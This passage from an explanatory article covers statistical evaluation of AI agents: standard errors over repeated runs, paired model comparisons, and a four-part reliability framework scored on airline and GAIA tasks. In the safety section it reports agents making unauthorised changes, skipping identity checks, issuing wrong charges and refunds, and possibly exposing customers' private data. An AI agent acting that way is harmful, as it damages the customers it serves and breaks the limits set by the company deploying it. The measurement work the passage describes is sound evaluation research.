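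Treating repeated runs as new tasks makes results look more precise than they are. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Counting the 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's score. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. On 104 banking tasks, the Qwen model in Milletarì and Kundu's study scored 47.9% before training and 62.4% afterwards, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the 14.5-point improvement was 1.2 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would have given 4.5. Readers can't make this calculation from leaderboards that publish only totals, because it requires the result for each task.

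Detecting small improvements still takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, about 36. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that few papers state how many runs they used. Results can vary more on live services, as the 23 repetitions of LiveMCPBench showed.

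### Predictable and less harmful failures

A company can tolerate an agent that sometimes fails if the company knows when to check the agent's work and the failures do little damage. Rabanser and colleagues therefore drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They measure these four parts with twelve scores.

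Predictability concerns how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how sure it was that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of all tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% every time, which doesn't help its owner decide which tasks to check. A second score therefore measures how often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. Guessing would be expected to score 0.50.

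On the airline tasks, the agent with 80.8% average success scores 0.82 for calibration but only 0.52 for telling its successes from its failures. A supervisor who reviewed only its least confident cases would therefore catch few more errors than one who picked cases at random. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. They have also generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling.

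To assess safety, a language model read the full record of each run, looked for violations such as an unauthorised change, a missing identity check or a wrong charge, and rated the severity of each as low, medium or high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest models committed far fewer violations, and most of those were not severe, but the judging model may have missed some.

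Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which average success rose rapidly. The gains in reliability were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and its approach varies between runs. However, the study used only one agent design per benchmark, and a different design might change the results, as it did for recovery from invalid calls.

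The combined reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and is meant to be independent of average success. But among the 13 agents on the March leaderboard, its rank correlation with average success is about 0.93, so the two measures rank the agents in nearly the same order. For the consistency of outcomes alone, the correlation is about 0.3. A buyer therefore learns more from the separate scores than from the combined one.

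The researchers leave safety out of the combined score because an average would hide rare disasters. A small test may also miss them entirely. If an agent exposes a customer's private data in 1% of runs, there is a 27% chance that it won't do so in any of the 130 airline runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a company would need about 3,000 runs.
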